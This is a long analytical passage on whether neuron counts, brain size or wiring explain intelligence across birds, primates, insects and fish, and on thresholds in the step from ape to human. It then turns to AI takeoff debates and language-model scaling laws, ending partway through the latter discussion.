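| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Capuchin | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus monkey | 89.0 | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |

Jackdaws, whose brains are 94 times smaller than gorillas', did slightly better than gorillas, and capuchins did as well as gorillas. Kabadayi and colleagues fitted a model to the ten bird species with data and found that absolute brain volume predicted success better than relative volume did. The coefficient for the logarithm of volume was 0.664. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a species' brain volume multiplies its odds of passing a trial by about 1.6. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, concluded that absolute size explains differences within a group of animals but not between groups.

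Soon afterwards, Olkowicz and colleagues published neuron counts for birds that offered a partial explanation, because birds pack their neurons very densely. A gorilla's brain has about 34 times the volume of a raven's, but its cortex has only about seven times as many neurons as the raven's pallium. If pallial neurons were all that mattered, a sevenfold gap should still produce a visible difference.

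The cylinder task may be too easy to show whether ravens or chimpanzees are more able, since both scored 100 per cent. It also rewards experience with transparent surfaces. All of Kabadayi's birds had encountered such surfaces since they were young, while four of the seven bird species in MacLean's sample improved from trial to trial, which suggests they were still learning to recognise a transparent barrier.

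A broader set of tests avoids some of these problems. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a battery of 15 tasks other researchers had designed for apes and human children. Nine tasks concerned the physical world, such as following food hidden under moving cups, choosing the larger quantity, or picking the tool that would work. Six were social, such as using a person's pointing or gaze. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months, though one dropped out in the second round. Pika and colleagues compared the ravens' results with existing scores for chimpanzees and orangutans.

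The ravens were close to the apes on quantities, causal reasoning and social tasks, but did worse on spatial ones. The fitted model implies that a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly in a spatial task were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's about 2.5 times. On causal tasks the chimpanzee's odds were about 1.45 times the raven's, and the confidence interval was consistent with no difference. With only eight ravens, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the species are equal. The statistical interaction behind the spatial result was reported as significant, but its P value of 0.059 misses the usual cutoff of 0.05.

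Scoring "on par with apes" on this battery means less than it seems to. Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, both Old World monkeys, had already scored about as well as great apes on the original version, with chimpanzees ahead of the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use. Since the battery barely separates monkeys from apes with several times as many cortical neurons, it is not surprising that it barely separates ravens from apes.

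Four parrot species took the same battery of tests and performed at chance on nearly everything, although parrots have as many pallial neurons as many primates do. Pika and colleagues suggest that upbringing may explain the difference between parrots and ravens, since the ravens' testers had raised them by hand and the parrots' testers had not. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reports that parrots have also done poorly on the cylinder task. Yet African grey parrots, kea and Goffin's cockatoos can all give up food now to get something better later, which by the usual definition is a harder test of self-control than the cylinder task. One grey parrot, Griffin, sometimes waited up to 15 minutes.

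### The case for pallial neurons

Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons should set a brain's capacity, because neurons do its processing. She considers brain mass a poor proxy for that number across different groups of animals. She counts pallial neurons because she argues that neurons in the cortex or pallium matter more for flexible behaviour than those in the cerebellum.

She also tested the idea on MacLean's self-control data. According to Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, the number of cortical or pallial neurons in primates and birds predicted performance in her test better than cranial capacity did. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, object that her analysis did not account for shared ancestry. Any weakness in the self-control tasks would also affect her results.

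The best direct support comes from wild birds. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2022) compared neuron counts with feeding innovations, which are reports of birds eating a new kind of food or getting food in a new way. They found that species with more pallial neurons innovate more, and that both absolute and relative brain size are linked to innovation. Caspar and colleagues, who are otherwise critics of the neuron theory, say this is the only study they know of that used counted neurons and also corrected for ancestry. They add that it covers one kind of behaviour in one class of animals. Feeding innovation has the advantage of needing no apparatus or human tester, but it can't be compared with anything a primate does in a laboratory.

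Bryer and colleagues studied a narrower skill, telling a larger quantity from a smaller one, by combining 49 studies of 672 animals from 33 bird and mammal species. They estimated each species' Weber fraction, the proportional difference an animal needs to tell two quantities apart. An animal with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can reliably distinguish 10 items from 12, while one with 0.5 needs a difference as large as 10 against 15. The density of neurons in the cortex or pallium was the strongest predictor of the Weber fraction among the brain measures. The researchers do not report an effect for the number of cortical neurons. Density and number are different properties, so this result poses a difficulty for the claim that number is the best single predictor.

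The study may not have tested neuron number fairly, however. Neuron counts were available for only 12 species. For the other primates, Bryer and colleagues estimated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass with the formula 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891. The formula gives 2.1 billion neurons for a 90-gram brain, roughly the size of a rhesus monkey's, while the actual count for a rhesus monkey is 1.7 billion. Because these estimates are calculated from brain mass alone, they cannot show whether neuron number predicts behaviour better than mass does.

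### Four animals and 83 people

In *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), Tegan McCaslin of the research group AI Impacts tried to hold neuron number fixed while varying the type of brain. McCaslin paired monkeys with parrots that have similar whole-brain neuron counts. The larger-brained pair was the squirrel monkey (3.2 billion neurons) and the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion), and the smaller-brained pair was the owl monkey (1.5 billion) and the grey parrot (1.6 billion).

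McCaslin collected published reports of wild behaviour for each animal's genus, summarised them, and removed details that would identify the animal as a bird or a primate. Participants then rated how cognitively complex the behaviour was. The reported total of 83 people probably consists of 77 online workers and a panel of six that included McCaslin herself. She had excluded other online workers who misunderstood the instructions.

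The two larger-brained animals scored higher when each kind of behaviour was weighted by how much participants thought it revealed about intelligence. Neither birds nor primates scored higher as a group. AI Impacts interprets this as weak support for the idea that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities, and as evidence against either type of brain being greatly superior.

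Nearly all of the effect of size came from tool use. On the pilot survey's ten-point scale, the squirrel monkey and macaw scored within 0.1 points of each other in that category, and about 3.6 points above the owl monkey and grey parrot. Ratings for care of the young did not differ significantly. Participants rated the owl monkey 1.5 points above the macaw in navigation and choice of shelter, but rated the macaw clearly higher in social behaviour.

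The tool-use scores are also the most doubtful, because McCaslin found no reports of tool use in the wild for either smaller-brained animal and treated that as inability. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity. Both smaller-brained animals are wary of new objects, and researchers have studied them less in the wild than squirrel monkeys. Another comparison of the same two parrot genera points the other way. Rössler and Auersperg describe a task in which a bird must pass up a less valued treat while a better one slowly rotates into reach. Grey parrots waited longer than two macaws of the same genus as the blue-and-yellow macaw, although macaws of that genus have larger brains.

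The raters were also not experts, the method has never been tested on animals whose ranking is known, and four genera are too few to separate the effect of neuron number from that of their other differences. The animals were matched by whole-brain neuron count, but birds have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, so their pallial counts were not matched. If intelligence depends on the number of pallial neurons, the raters should have judged the two birds more intelligent than the primates they were paired with, but they did not.

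### Tyrannosaurus and the problem of body size

In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated dinosaurs' forebrain neuron counts from endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the braincase, and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. The proposal depends on these estimates and on the assumption that animals with similar neuron counts have similar abilities. In 2024, Caspar and colleagues disputed both. Jensen and colleagues then criticised Caspar's paper, and Caspar's team replied in December 2025.

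The three papers other than Herculano-Houzel's agree that nobody can estimate a dinosaur's neuron count well enough to infer its intelligence. A living reptile's brain may fill only part of its braincase, and nobody knows how much of the braincase a dinosaur's brain filled or how densely its neurons were packed. Jensen and Caspar disagree about what we can infer from neuron counts in living animals, and about what to expect from a warm-blooded dinosaur.

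Jensen and colleagues argue that the number of forebrain neurons is the best available brain-based guide to cognitive ability in birds and mammals, and cite 16 papers in support. Caspar and colleagues reply that none of the 16 considers neuron counts directly. Most emphasise relative brain size or find an effect of both relative and absolute size, and one found an effect only for the cerebellum. Caspar and colleagues are right about the citations, but this shows that evidence for neuron counts is scarce, not that neuron counts predict ability badly.

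A second disagreement concerns warm-bloodedness. Jensen and colleagues rely on the endothermic brain hypothesis, which proposes that animals with a fast metabolism need a lot of food and so evolved bigger brains, denser neurons and better foraging. If so, warm-blooded dinosaurs might have had some of the abilities of birds. Caspar and colleagues reply with the fossil record. Several lines of evidence suggest that early meat-eating dinosaurs were already warm-blooded, yet some of their descendants kept small, reptile-like brains for about 150 million years. Various living fish also have high neuron densities despite being cold-blooded.

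The disagreement with the widest consequences is about body size. Jensen and colleagues say that forebrain neuron counts in birds, mammals and reptiles do not scale simply with body size. Caspar and colleagues agree that a crow has vastly more neurons than a lizard of the same weight, but argue that counts do scale with body size within groups. Body mass explains 78 to 82 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals, about 90 per cent among primates alone, 60 per cent across birds, and 88 per cent among parrots and songbirds. If bigger animals reliably have more forebrain neurons, some of those neurons probably serve the bigger body, and a seven-tonne dinosaur could have had many of them without being clever.

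This is a serious objection to comparing raw counts between a macaw and a macaque. But the percentages weaken the comparison less than they seem to, because they come from logarithmic scales covering animals from mice to elephants, on which large differences look small. Caspar and colleagues write that humans have about the number of neurons one would predict for their body size, but a gorilla is much heavier than a person and has about half as many cortical neurons. A twofold difference barely moves a point on such a graph, though few people would call the difference between a gorilla and a human small. Body mass may therefore explain most of the variation in neuron number but not the part that matters most for intelligence.

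In 2024, Caspar's team argued that some whales have more cortical neurons than humans but are no cleverer. The team withdrew that argument after the new minke whale count.

### Layout and connections

Comparing animals by their total number of neurons assumes that neurons are interchangeable. Robert Barton, Louise Barrett, Onur Güntürkün and others have argued that neuron counts alone may not be decisive, especially when comparing distantly related species whose brains are organised differently. In birds, for example, the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the pallium, does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals, including controlling impulses. Rössler and Auersperg cite work that correlates the relative size of another pallial region with feeding innovation. They also describe a nucleus linking the forebrain and cerebellum that is much larger in parrots than in other birds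 and that researchers think helps with fine motor control. Two birds could have the same total but very different numbers of neurons in these regions.

The most obvious difference in layout between bird and mammal brains seems to matter little, which partly supports those who favour neuron counts. The mammalian cortex is arranged in layers and the avian pallium mostly in clusters, yet ravens come close to apes on many tasks. Stacho and colleagues also found that the fibres of the bird pallium form repeating circuits similar to those in the mammalian cortex. The number and pattern of connections may matter a great deal, but nobody has mapped them across species, so no comparison of ravens, parrots and apes has been able to include them.

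Leaving out the cerebellum needs to be justified. In Bryer's analysis, the density of neurons in the cerebellum predicted how well animals judged quantities, though the effect vanished among primates, and the number of cerebellar neurons had no effect. AI Impacts notes that, according to recent work, the human cerebellum is involved in thinking as well as movement. Excluding it also favors the theory, because the theory's main evidence is that its ranking of species looks right, and the exclusion makes the ranking look right for elephants.

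### Individuals of one species

Evidence is mixed on whether individuals with more neurons do better than others of their species. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and do better on some tests than guppies bred for smaller ones. In laboratory mice, neuron numbers in several brain regions did not predict performance on a set of behavioural tests. Raccoons that did best on a puzzle box had more cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but Bryer and colleagues caution that the extra cells may have been glia rather than neurons.

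Nobody can count the neurons in a living person, so studies of neuron number and intelligence in living people use substitutes such as the volume or thickness of the cortex. Caspar and colleagues describe a moderate link between such measures and intelligence, with marked differences between the sexes.

These findings are a weaker test of the theory than they seem. Individuals of one species differ much less in neuron number than species do. A rhesus monkey has more than a hundred times as many cortical neurons as a mouse, while two mice from one colony may differ by a fraction. Upbringing, health, motivation and counting errors can easily hide the effect of this small difference. The guppy result is stronger because selective breeding widened the gap, although selecting for brain size may also have changed other traits. Herculano-Houzel's theory is also about species, not individuals. Still,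 Caspar and colleagues fairly point out that anyone who says more neurons must mean better performance should expect at least some effect within a species.

### Too few species and too much in common

Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains, and all did well on the cylinder task, but they could have inherited both the large brain and the ability to do well from the same ancestor. An ordinary correlation would count them as four separate pieces of evidence, when they may amount to little more than one.

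Phylogenetic regression corrects for this by letting the model expect close relatives to be alike. Bryer and colleagues did it with a matrix of expected similarities between species:

M = λV + (1 − λ)I

Here V holds the similarities between species that the family tree predicts, and I is a matrix that represents every species as independent. Researchers estimate λ from the data. If λ is 0, ancestry has no influence, and if λ is 1, species resemble each other as much as the tree predicts. Bryer's team found that λ was above zero for performance at judging quantities, so ignoring ancestry would have overstated the amount of independent evidence.

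Brain size, neuron number and body size also rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them accounts for differences in intelligence. *Whatever you want* reports that body size explains over 90 per cent of the variation in primate brain size. In a regression with two predictors, the uncertainty about each one's effect grows as the predictors become more correlated. If one explains 90 per cent of the variation in the other, the variance of each estimate is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Researchers would need about ten times as many species to reach the same precision, and Bryer and colleagues had cortical neuron counts for 12. Different measures can therefore be the best predictor in different studies, depending on which species and tests the researchers use.

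Tests can also favour some bodies and habits over others. In the ape battery, an animal chooses between cups that a human moves around on a table, and researchers had to count a peck or a pointing beak as a raven's choice. Pika and colleagues suspect that their ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food, which would be natural because ravens hide food from their companions. This might explain why they did worst on the tasks about where food was hidden, although they remember their own hiding places well. A species with many neurons may therefore score low because neuron number matters less than expected, or only because the test doesn't suit the animal.

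## Does the animal record show a threshold, such as the step from ape to human?

Researchers have not found a neuron count at which animals suddenly become intelligent, and bees and fish do several things that people once thought only large brains could do. The best candidate for a jump is the step from apes to humans, but it happened only once, and brain size, language and culture all changed along the way, so several explanations fit.

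### What a million neurons can do

A honeybee has just under a million neurons, about one-seventieth as many as a mouse, and it can learn a rule. In an experiment that Martin Giurfa and colleagues published in 2001, each bee flew past a coloured sample into a Y-shaped maze and found sugar water in the arm with the same colour. After training, the bees also matched black-and-white patterns, which had never earned them a reward. Bees that had learned to match smells went on to match colours. The bees had therefore learned something like "choose the one that matches". Other bees learned to choose the one that differs.

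Bees can also count a little, up to about four. Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan (2008) trained them to find food beside a particular landmark in a tunnel, such as the third. When the researchers changed the spacing between landmarks, the bees still searched near the correct one. Bumblebees can learn a task that resembles tool use. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) rewarded them for moving a small ball to the middle of a platform. Bees that had watched a trained bee fetch the farthest of three balls usually moved the nearest one, so they were not simply copying.

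In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that small circuits are enough for much of this. Network models suggest that counting and sorting things into categories need very few neurons. On their account, large animals have large brains partly because they need larger neurons. Large brains also hold more copies of the same circuits, which sharpen the senses and enlarge memory but are unlikely to produce new kinds of behaviour.

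This is strong evidence that learning a rule or counting to four doesn't require a big brain. It is weaker evidence that brain size hardly matters, because a bee learns one matching rule after dozens of rewards, and size could still affect how many rules an animal can hold and combine.

### Fish that use anvils

Some wrasses, which are reef fish, carry a shellfish in their jaws to a rock or coral and slam it there until the shell breaks. Captive wrasses sometimes do the same with food pellets that are too big, so the behaviour does not look like a fixed reflex. Under stricter definitions, this is not tool use, because the fish holds the food rather than the rock or coral.

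Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, used the isotropic fractionator to count brain cells in 11 species of bony fish, without separating neurons from other cells. One tool-using wrasse, *Choerodon anchorago*, averaged 185 million cells, or 146 million without one unusually large fish. Its brain weighs only a third of a gram but has more cells than a mouse's, which has about 111 million.

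The two tool-using species had the most brain cells in the sample, so the study does not rule out that cell number matters. But the second of them, *Thalassoma hardwicke*, had 117 million cells, 16 per cent more than the trout's 101 million. Trout are not known to use anvils, and a threshold is unlikely to fall within so small a gap.

The clearer difference was in the connections. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain that includes the pallium, makes up 24 per cent of brain mass in wrasses and 15 per cent in the other fish, but its share of the cells is not significantly larger in wrasses. The extra mass comes from thick bundles of fibres that link the pallium to the inferior lobe, a structure that mammals and birds lack. Trout and zebrafish do not have these bundles, but cichlids do. Nobody has reported tool use in cichlids, so the fibres cannot be the whole explanation either.

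### Mice and reptiles

A lizard has far fewer neurons than a mouse of the same weight. If a threshold lay between them, there should be a task that mice can learn and reptiles cannot, but reptiles have learned the obvious candidates. Rodents do well in the radial maze, where an animal does best by remembering which of eight arms it has already emptied of food. In 2007, Anna Wilkinson and colleagues found that a red-footed tortoise also did better than chance. Manuel Leal and Brian Powell (2012) found that some tropical lizards could learn to remove a disc covering hidden food, and that a few switched when a different disc became the right one.

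These studies used one tortoise and a few lizards, so they show only that such learning is possible in a reptile. Mice probably learn faster and cope with more variations, but nobody has a fair measure of how much, because reptiles slow down when they are cold and eat less often than mice, which makes food a weak reward. No test battery like the ape one in the previous section compares mice with reptiles, so this is one of the least tested parts of the record.

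### Changes in wiring

If neuron counts do not mark the important steps, the way neurons connect might. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) proposes five major transitions in the history of nervous systems, each of which changed how information flows through them.

| Organisation | Example | Flow of information | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Local links between sensors and muscles, with no brain | Getting used to a stimulus, simple associations |
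| Centralised | Flatworm, roundworm | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining several senses, learning that depends on context |
| Recurrent | Insects | Loops that feed later results back to earlier stages | Working memory, simple abstract rules |
| Laminated | Birds, mammals | Many loops that work in parallel on the same information | Planning and prediction over several timescales |
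| Reflective | Humans | The brain represents its own flow of information and changes it | Efficient use of symbolic language, learning how to approach a task |

"Laminated" refers to how the circuits work, so the clustered pallium of birds counts as well as the layered cortex of mammals.

The step to recurrence shows why wiring can matter more than size. Suppose a task takes ten stages, and at each stage 1,000 units pass signals to 1,000 others. A one-way network needs ten sets of a million connections. A network with a loop can use one set ten times, which saves nine million connections, but it has to finish one input before starting the next. The loop also keeps a signal circulating after the stimulus has gone. This gives an insect the short-term memory it needs to compare a sample with a later choice, as Giurfa's bees did.

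Barron and colleagues think evolution made such changes to save energy. A lineage might gain no new ability at first, but its descendants could then evolve abilities that were not possible before. This kind of threshold would not appear as a sudden rise in test scores or correspond to a particular neuron count.

The proposal is hard to test because brains do not fossilise, and Barron and colleagues say they are explaining how the transitions could have happened. Other theorists place the divisions elsewhere. Daniel Dennett distinguished four kinds of creature by how they learn, and Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka list five transitions that include imagination and symbols. The last step in the table is the least secure, because Barron and colleagues locate the change mainly in the frontal lobes but do not identify a circuit that people have and chimpanzees lack.

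### From ape to human

Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) gives chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons. Humans have 16 billion, about 2.5 times as many as chimpanzees and about 1.8 times as many as gorillas, which have 9 billion. The difference in what the species have achieved is much larger, since humans have been to the Moon. Either there is a threshold between 9 and 16 billion neurons, or ability rises so steeply with neuron count that doubling the count makes a very large difference.

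Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a detailed version of the second view. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, expects self-improving AI systems to become far more capable very quickly, and he bases part of his case on human evolution. If returns had been diminishing, each improvement in hominid brains would have taken evolution much longer than the one before, and he sees no sign of this.

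His argument about brain size starts from the energy the human brain uses, about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking for 19 per cent. If extra thinking added little to fitness, natural selection would favour using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy, and larger brains must have supplied it. He concludes that better brain designs made size more valuable.

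Yudkowsky does not conclude that there is a size threshold. He says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but that this "tells us very little" because most of the difference is probably in how the brain works. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a human, the change would probably have taken much less than several million years. The value of extra hardware depends on the design that runs on it, so in his words "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed". He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

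The cost argument shows that bigger brains gave hominids a net benefit at the time, but not how large that benefit was. A size threshold concerns how much more a brain of fixed design would do at twice the size, which the argument cannot show.

### Was evolution selecting for intelligence?

The leading reply is that the jump came from a change in what natural selection favored. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that chimpanzees did not evolve under strong pressure to make technology, do science or pass on culture. They needed to find food, raise young and deal with rivals, and the gap between them and humans is much smaller at those tasks. Abilities that had been under little selection could improve rapidly once they began to matter. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects AI progress to be smoother.

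Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended the reply with an analogy. A physics student who needs abstract algebra may learn it quickly, having already picked up the relevant skills over years of studying physics. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, even though their ability in physics had not jumped.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) examines Christiano's claim that evolution neglected culture. Ngo writes that chimpanzees have good general and social skills but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations, with rough probabilities. Culture may not be useful until other skills are good enough (40 per cent). It may be useful to a group but hard for individual selection to favour, because a speaker needs a listener (45 per cent). Or the skills may be too complex to evolve quickly (15 per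 cent). Only the second fits Christiano's claim well, and Ngo has a doubt about it. Chimpanzees behave altruistically in other ways, so evolution can sometimes overcome such cooperation problems.

The first explanation has simple mathematics behind it. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives on average for 1/(1 − p) attempts at copying, including the one that fails. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 increases that average only from 2 attempts to 2.2, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20, and at 0.99 it reaches 100. Because the same small gain in accuracy matters far more when accuracy is already high, steady improvement in a species' memory and attention could make culture suddenly worthwhile.

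That curve is steep, but it has no jump. A tipping point appears when several learners copy each expert. With two learners per expert, a skill dies out if p is one half or less and can spread if p is higher. This threshold is in copying accuracy, which may depend on neuron number only indirectly, and it differs from skill to skill. One reader of Ngo's essay noted that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Easy skills would pass their tipping points first, so the total number of skills might rise quite smoothly.

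Ngo and Shah disagree about what would happen if breeders selected monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, an experiment nobody can run. Shah expects steady progress, while Ngo leans slightly towards another abrupt rise. Christiano explains the human jump without a threshold in brain size, which weakens the inference from the jump to a threshold, but his explanation relies on selection pressures that nobody has measured.

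### Culture, capacity or a special ability

Part of the puzzle disappears if human achievement is a poor measure of an individual mind. No single person could design a Moon rocket from scratch. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human brilliance to communities sharing information across generations. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues similarly in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that most of what other animals learn is lost when they die, and that human progress sped up when culture removed this bottleneck.

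The best direct comparison partly supports this view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the ape battery to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones, which included learning from a demonstration. Since the number of cortical neurons is set before birth, the children already had more than twice as many as the chimpanzees, yet this gave them no clear advantage with objects. But the children were very young, and a larger brain might help only after years of learning.

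According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, the sequences of marks that hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe more than 40,000 years ago could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia about 5,000 years ago. If that analysis is right, people had the brains needed for writing tens of thousands of years before they kept written records.

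Culture still needs a brain that can absorb it. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they had a million years and a device that passed skills directly between them. He accepts that the ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that humans have crossed, but doubts that most of the gains have already come. He argues that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past that threshold, because the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing.

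Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, propose that the change behind human intelligence was quantitative. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They think humans gained capacity through a denser and larger cortex, and that this was enough to produce language, mathematics and complex tools.

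Other species often manage a simpler version of a supposedly human skill. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned to solve one-stage and two-stage puzzle boxes by watching others, but only the children, aged three to four, learned the three-stage solution. Macaques can learn to group symbols into nested patterns, but they need more training than people do. People, by contrast, learn about 2,000 bits of information about word meanings every day until adulthood, or about 13 million bits (1.6 megabytes) by age 18.

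The theory could also explain Herrmann's result. Learning from others may require more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. Children could therefore do better on social tasks without a special social instinct.

The weak point of this account is the link to neurons. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that a moderate increase in neuron density leads to "exponential increases" in capacity, but they give no formula for predicting how large these would be. Gorillas have about 40 per cent more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, yet they did slightly worse on the cylinder task, and no one has shown that they are generally cleverer. Partial success in animals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that other species do not entirely lack a skill. A specific human change could still have improved an ability that apes already had.

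Language is the most popular candidate for such a change. Some linguists have proposed that a single mutation let humans combine two elements into a new unit without limit, which would let them put one sentence inside another. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that some languages do not embed sentences at all, and that people lose track after about two levels in certain constructions. They add that Kanzi, a trained bonobo, understood sentences, though his own utterances were shorter than a two-year-old's. But Ngo points out that no wild animal has anything like a simple language, including parrots, which can pronounce words. Kanzi shows that human training can bring out some of the ability, but nobody has explained why no ape population uses it.

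Others have looked for a special part of the brain, usually the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and abstract thought. Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2016) counted its neurons in humans and seven other primates. It held about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in each species, or about 1.3 billion neurons in humans. They concluded that the human prefrontal cortex is exceptional only in its absolute number of neurons. But the seven other species were monkeys and a galago, not apes, so the study did not directly test the step from ape to human.

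Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) disagreed. They measured volume in brain scans and found that the prefrontal cortex's share of cortical grey matter was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques, and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. Gabi's group and Donahue's drew the region's border differently, and a share of volume need not match a share of neurons. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of work on monkeys and humans, finds that basic functions are continuous between them but that the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, shows a "spectacular development" in humans. Gabi's total covered the whole region, so it could not reveal a shift within it. Cantlon and Piantadosi take a middle position, arguing that prefrontal expansion continued a trend that began in an ancestor humans share with other apes. Even Donahue's figures imply only a modest difference in share between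 humans and chimpanzees.

These explanations overlap, and a combination may be right. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, call the subject "poorly understood". *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, draws on their work to suggest that every human ability might exist in some other species, and that only the combination is unique.

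### Which thresholds fit the record?

The animal record fits well with the idea of minimum sizes for particular tasks, if "size" means something like memory. The Open Encyclopedia entry explains that an animal has to remember four items to recognise the pattern ABAB. An animal that can hold only three will fail however long it trains, so a smooth increase in memory can produce sudden success on one test. Nobody knows how to convert such minimums into neuron counts, and the bee experiments suggest that some of them are very low.

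Evidence for a sudden jump in general ability is much weaker, because no living land animal has a cortical neuron count between a gorilla's 9 billion and a human's 16 billion. The species that probably did are extinct, and their skulls preserve only brain volume. According to Neuroscience News, early toolmakers had brains about the size of a gorilla's. Brains began to grow steadily about 1.8 million years ago and tripled in size over the next 1.5 million years. This growth was fast for evolution but still gradual, and the gap between living apes and humans looks abrupt partly because the species in between died out.

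Brain size and skill did not always go together in extinct humans either. *Evolution of human intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, puts the brain of *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, at about 380 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's. It credits the species with stone tools as sophisticated as those of the much larger-brained *Homo erectus*. If that is right, a species did not need a brain much bigger than an ape's to make such tools or to learn from earlier generations how to make them. But stone tools are only a small part of what a species can do, and a brain that shrank from a larger one may have kept the larger brain's improved design.

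Whether there is a single minimum for intelligence depends on what counts as intelligence. If solving problems about as well as apes is enough, several groups of animals qualify. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists elephants, whales and certain birds among the animals that independently evolved abilities much like those of apes, despite very different brains. Ravens have 1.2 billion pallial neurons and elephants have 5.6 billion cortical neurons, which makes a shared minimum hard to locate.

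If the criterion is a technological civilisation, only one lineage has met it. That lineage shows that about 16 billion cortical neurons can be enough, given the right design and history. It does not show whether fewer would have been enough, which of the many changes along the way was decisive, or how likely the outcome was. As Yudkowsky notes, planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to observe its absence, so people would see one success in their own past whether it was almost inevitable or extremely rare.

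A second lineage that passed the human neuron count would make it much easier to test for a threshold. The best candidates are large members of the dolphin family. The pilot whale's count is disputed and could be far above or far below the human one. Sam Ridgway and colleagues (2019) estimated about 43 billion neocortical neurons for the killer whale. If such high counts are right, passing the human count does not by itself produce language or technology. If the true counts are as low as the scaling rule predicts for the pilot whale, humans are the only test case.

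## Do artificial neural networks gain abilities suddenly as they grow?

Researchers can't rerun the one steep rise in ability seen in animals, from ape to human, but they can train one artificial network design at many sizes and give each network the same test. The error that training reduces falls smoothly as networks grow, with no sudden drop at any size. But scores on particular tests sometimes stay near chance while networks grow many times larger, then climb steeply. Since 2022, researchers have debated how many of these climbs reflect sudden changes in the networks and how many result from the way the tests are scored.

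### A formula for prediction error

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text, it gives every possible token a probability. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half means an error of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth means an error of 2.30. The loss is the average of these errors.

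In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error falls along a smooth curve as a network gains parameters. Formulas for such curves are known as scaling laws. The most famous one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

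error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too few training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the second term to 46 per cent of its old value, and multiplying the tokens by ten cuts the third to 52 per cent. Neither term drops suddenly at any point.

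DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher, so most of the avoidable error came from too little text. It gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94, after rounding, for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each model needed between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula therefore predicts that a network a quarter of Gopher's size would do slightly better for about the same training compute.

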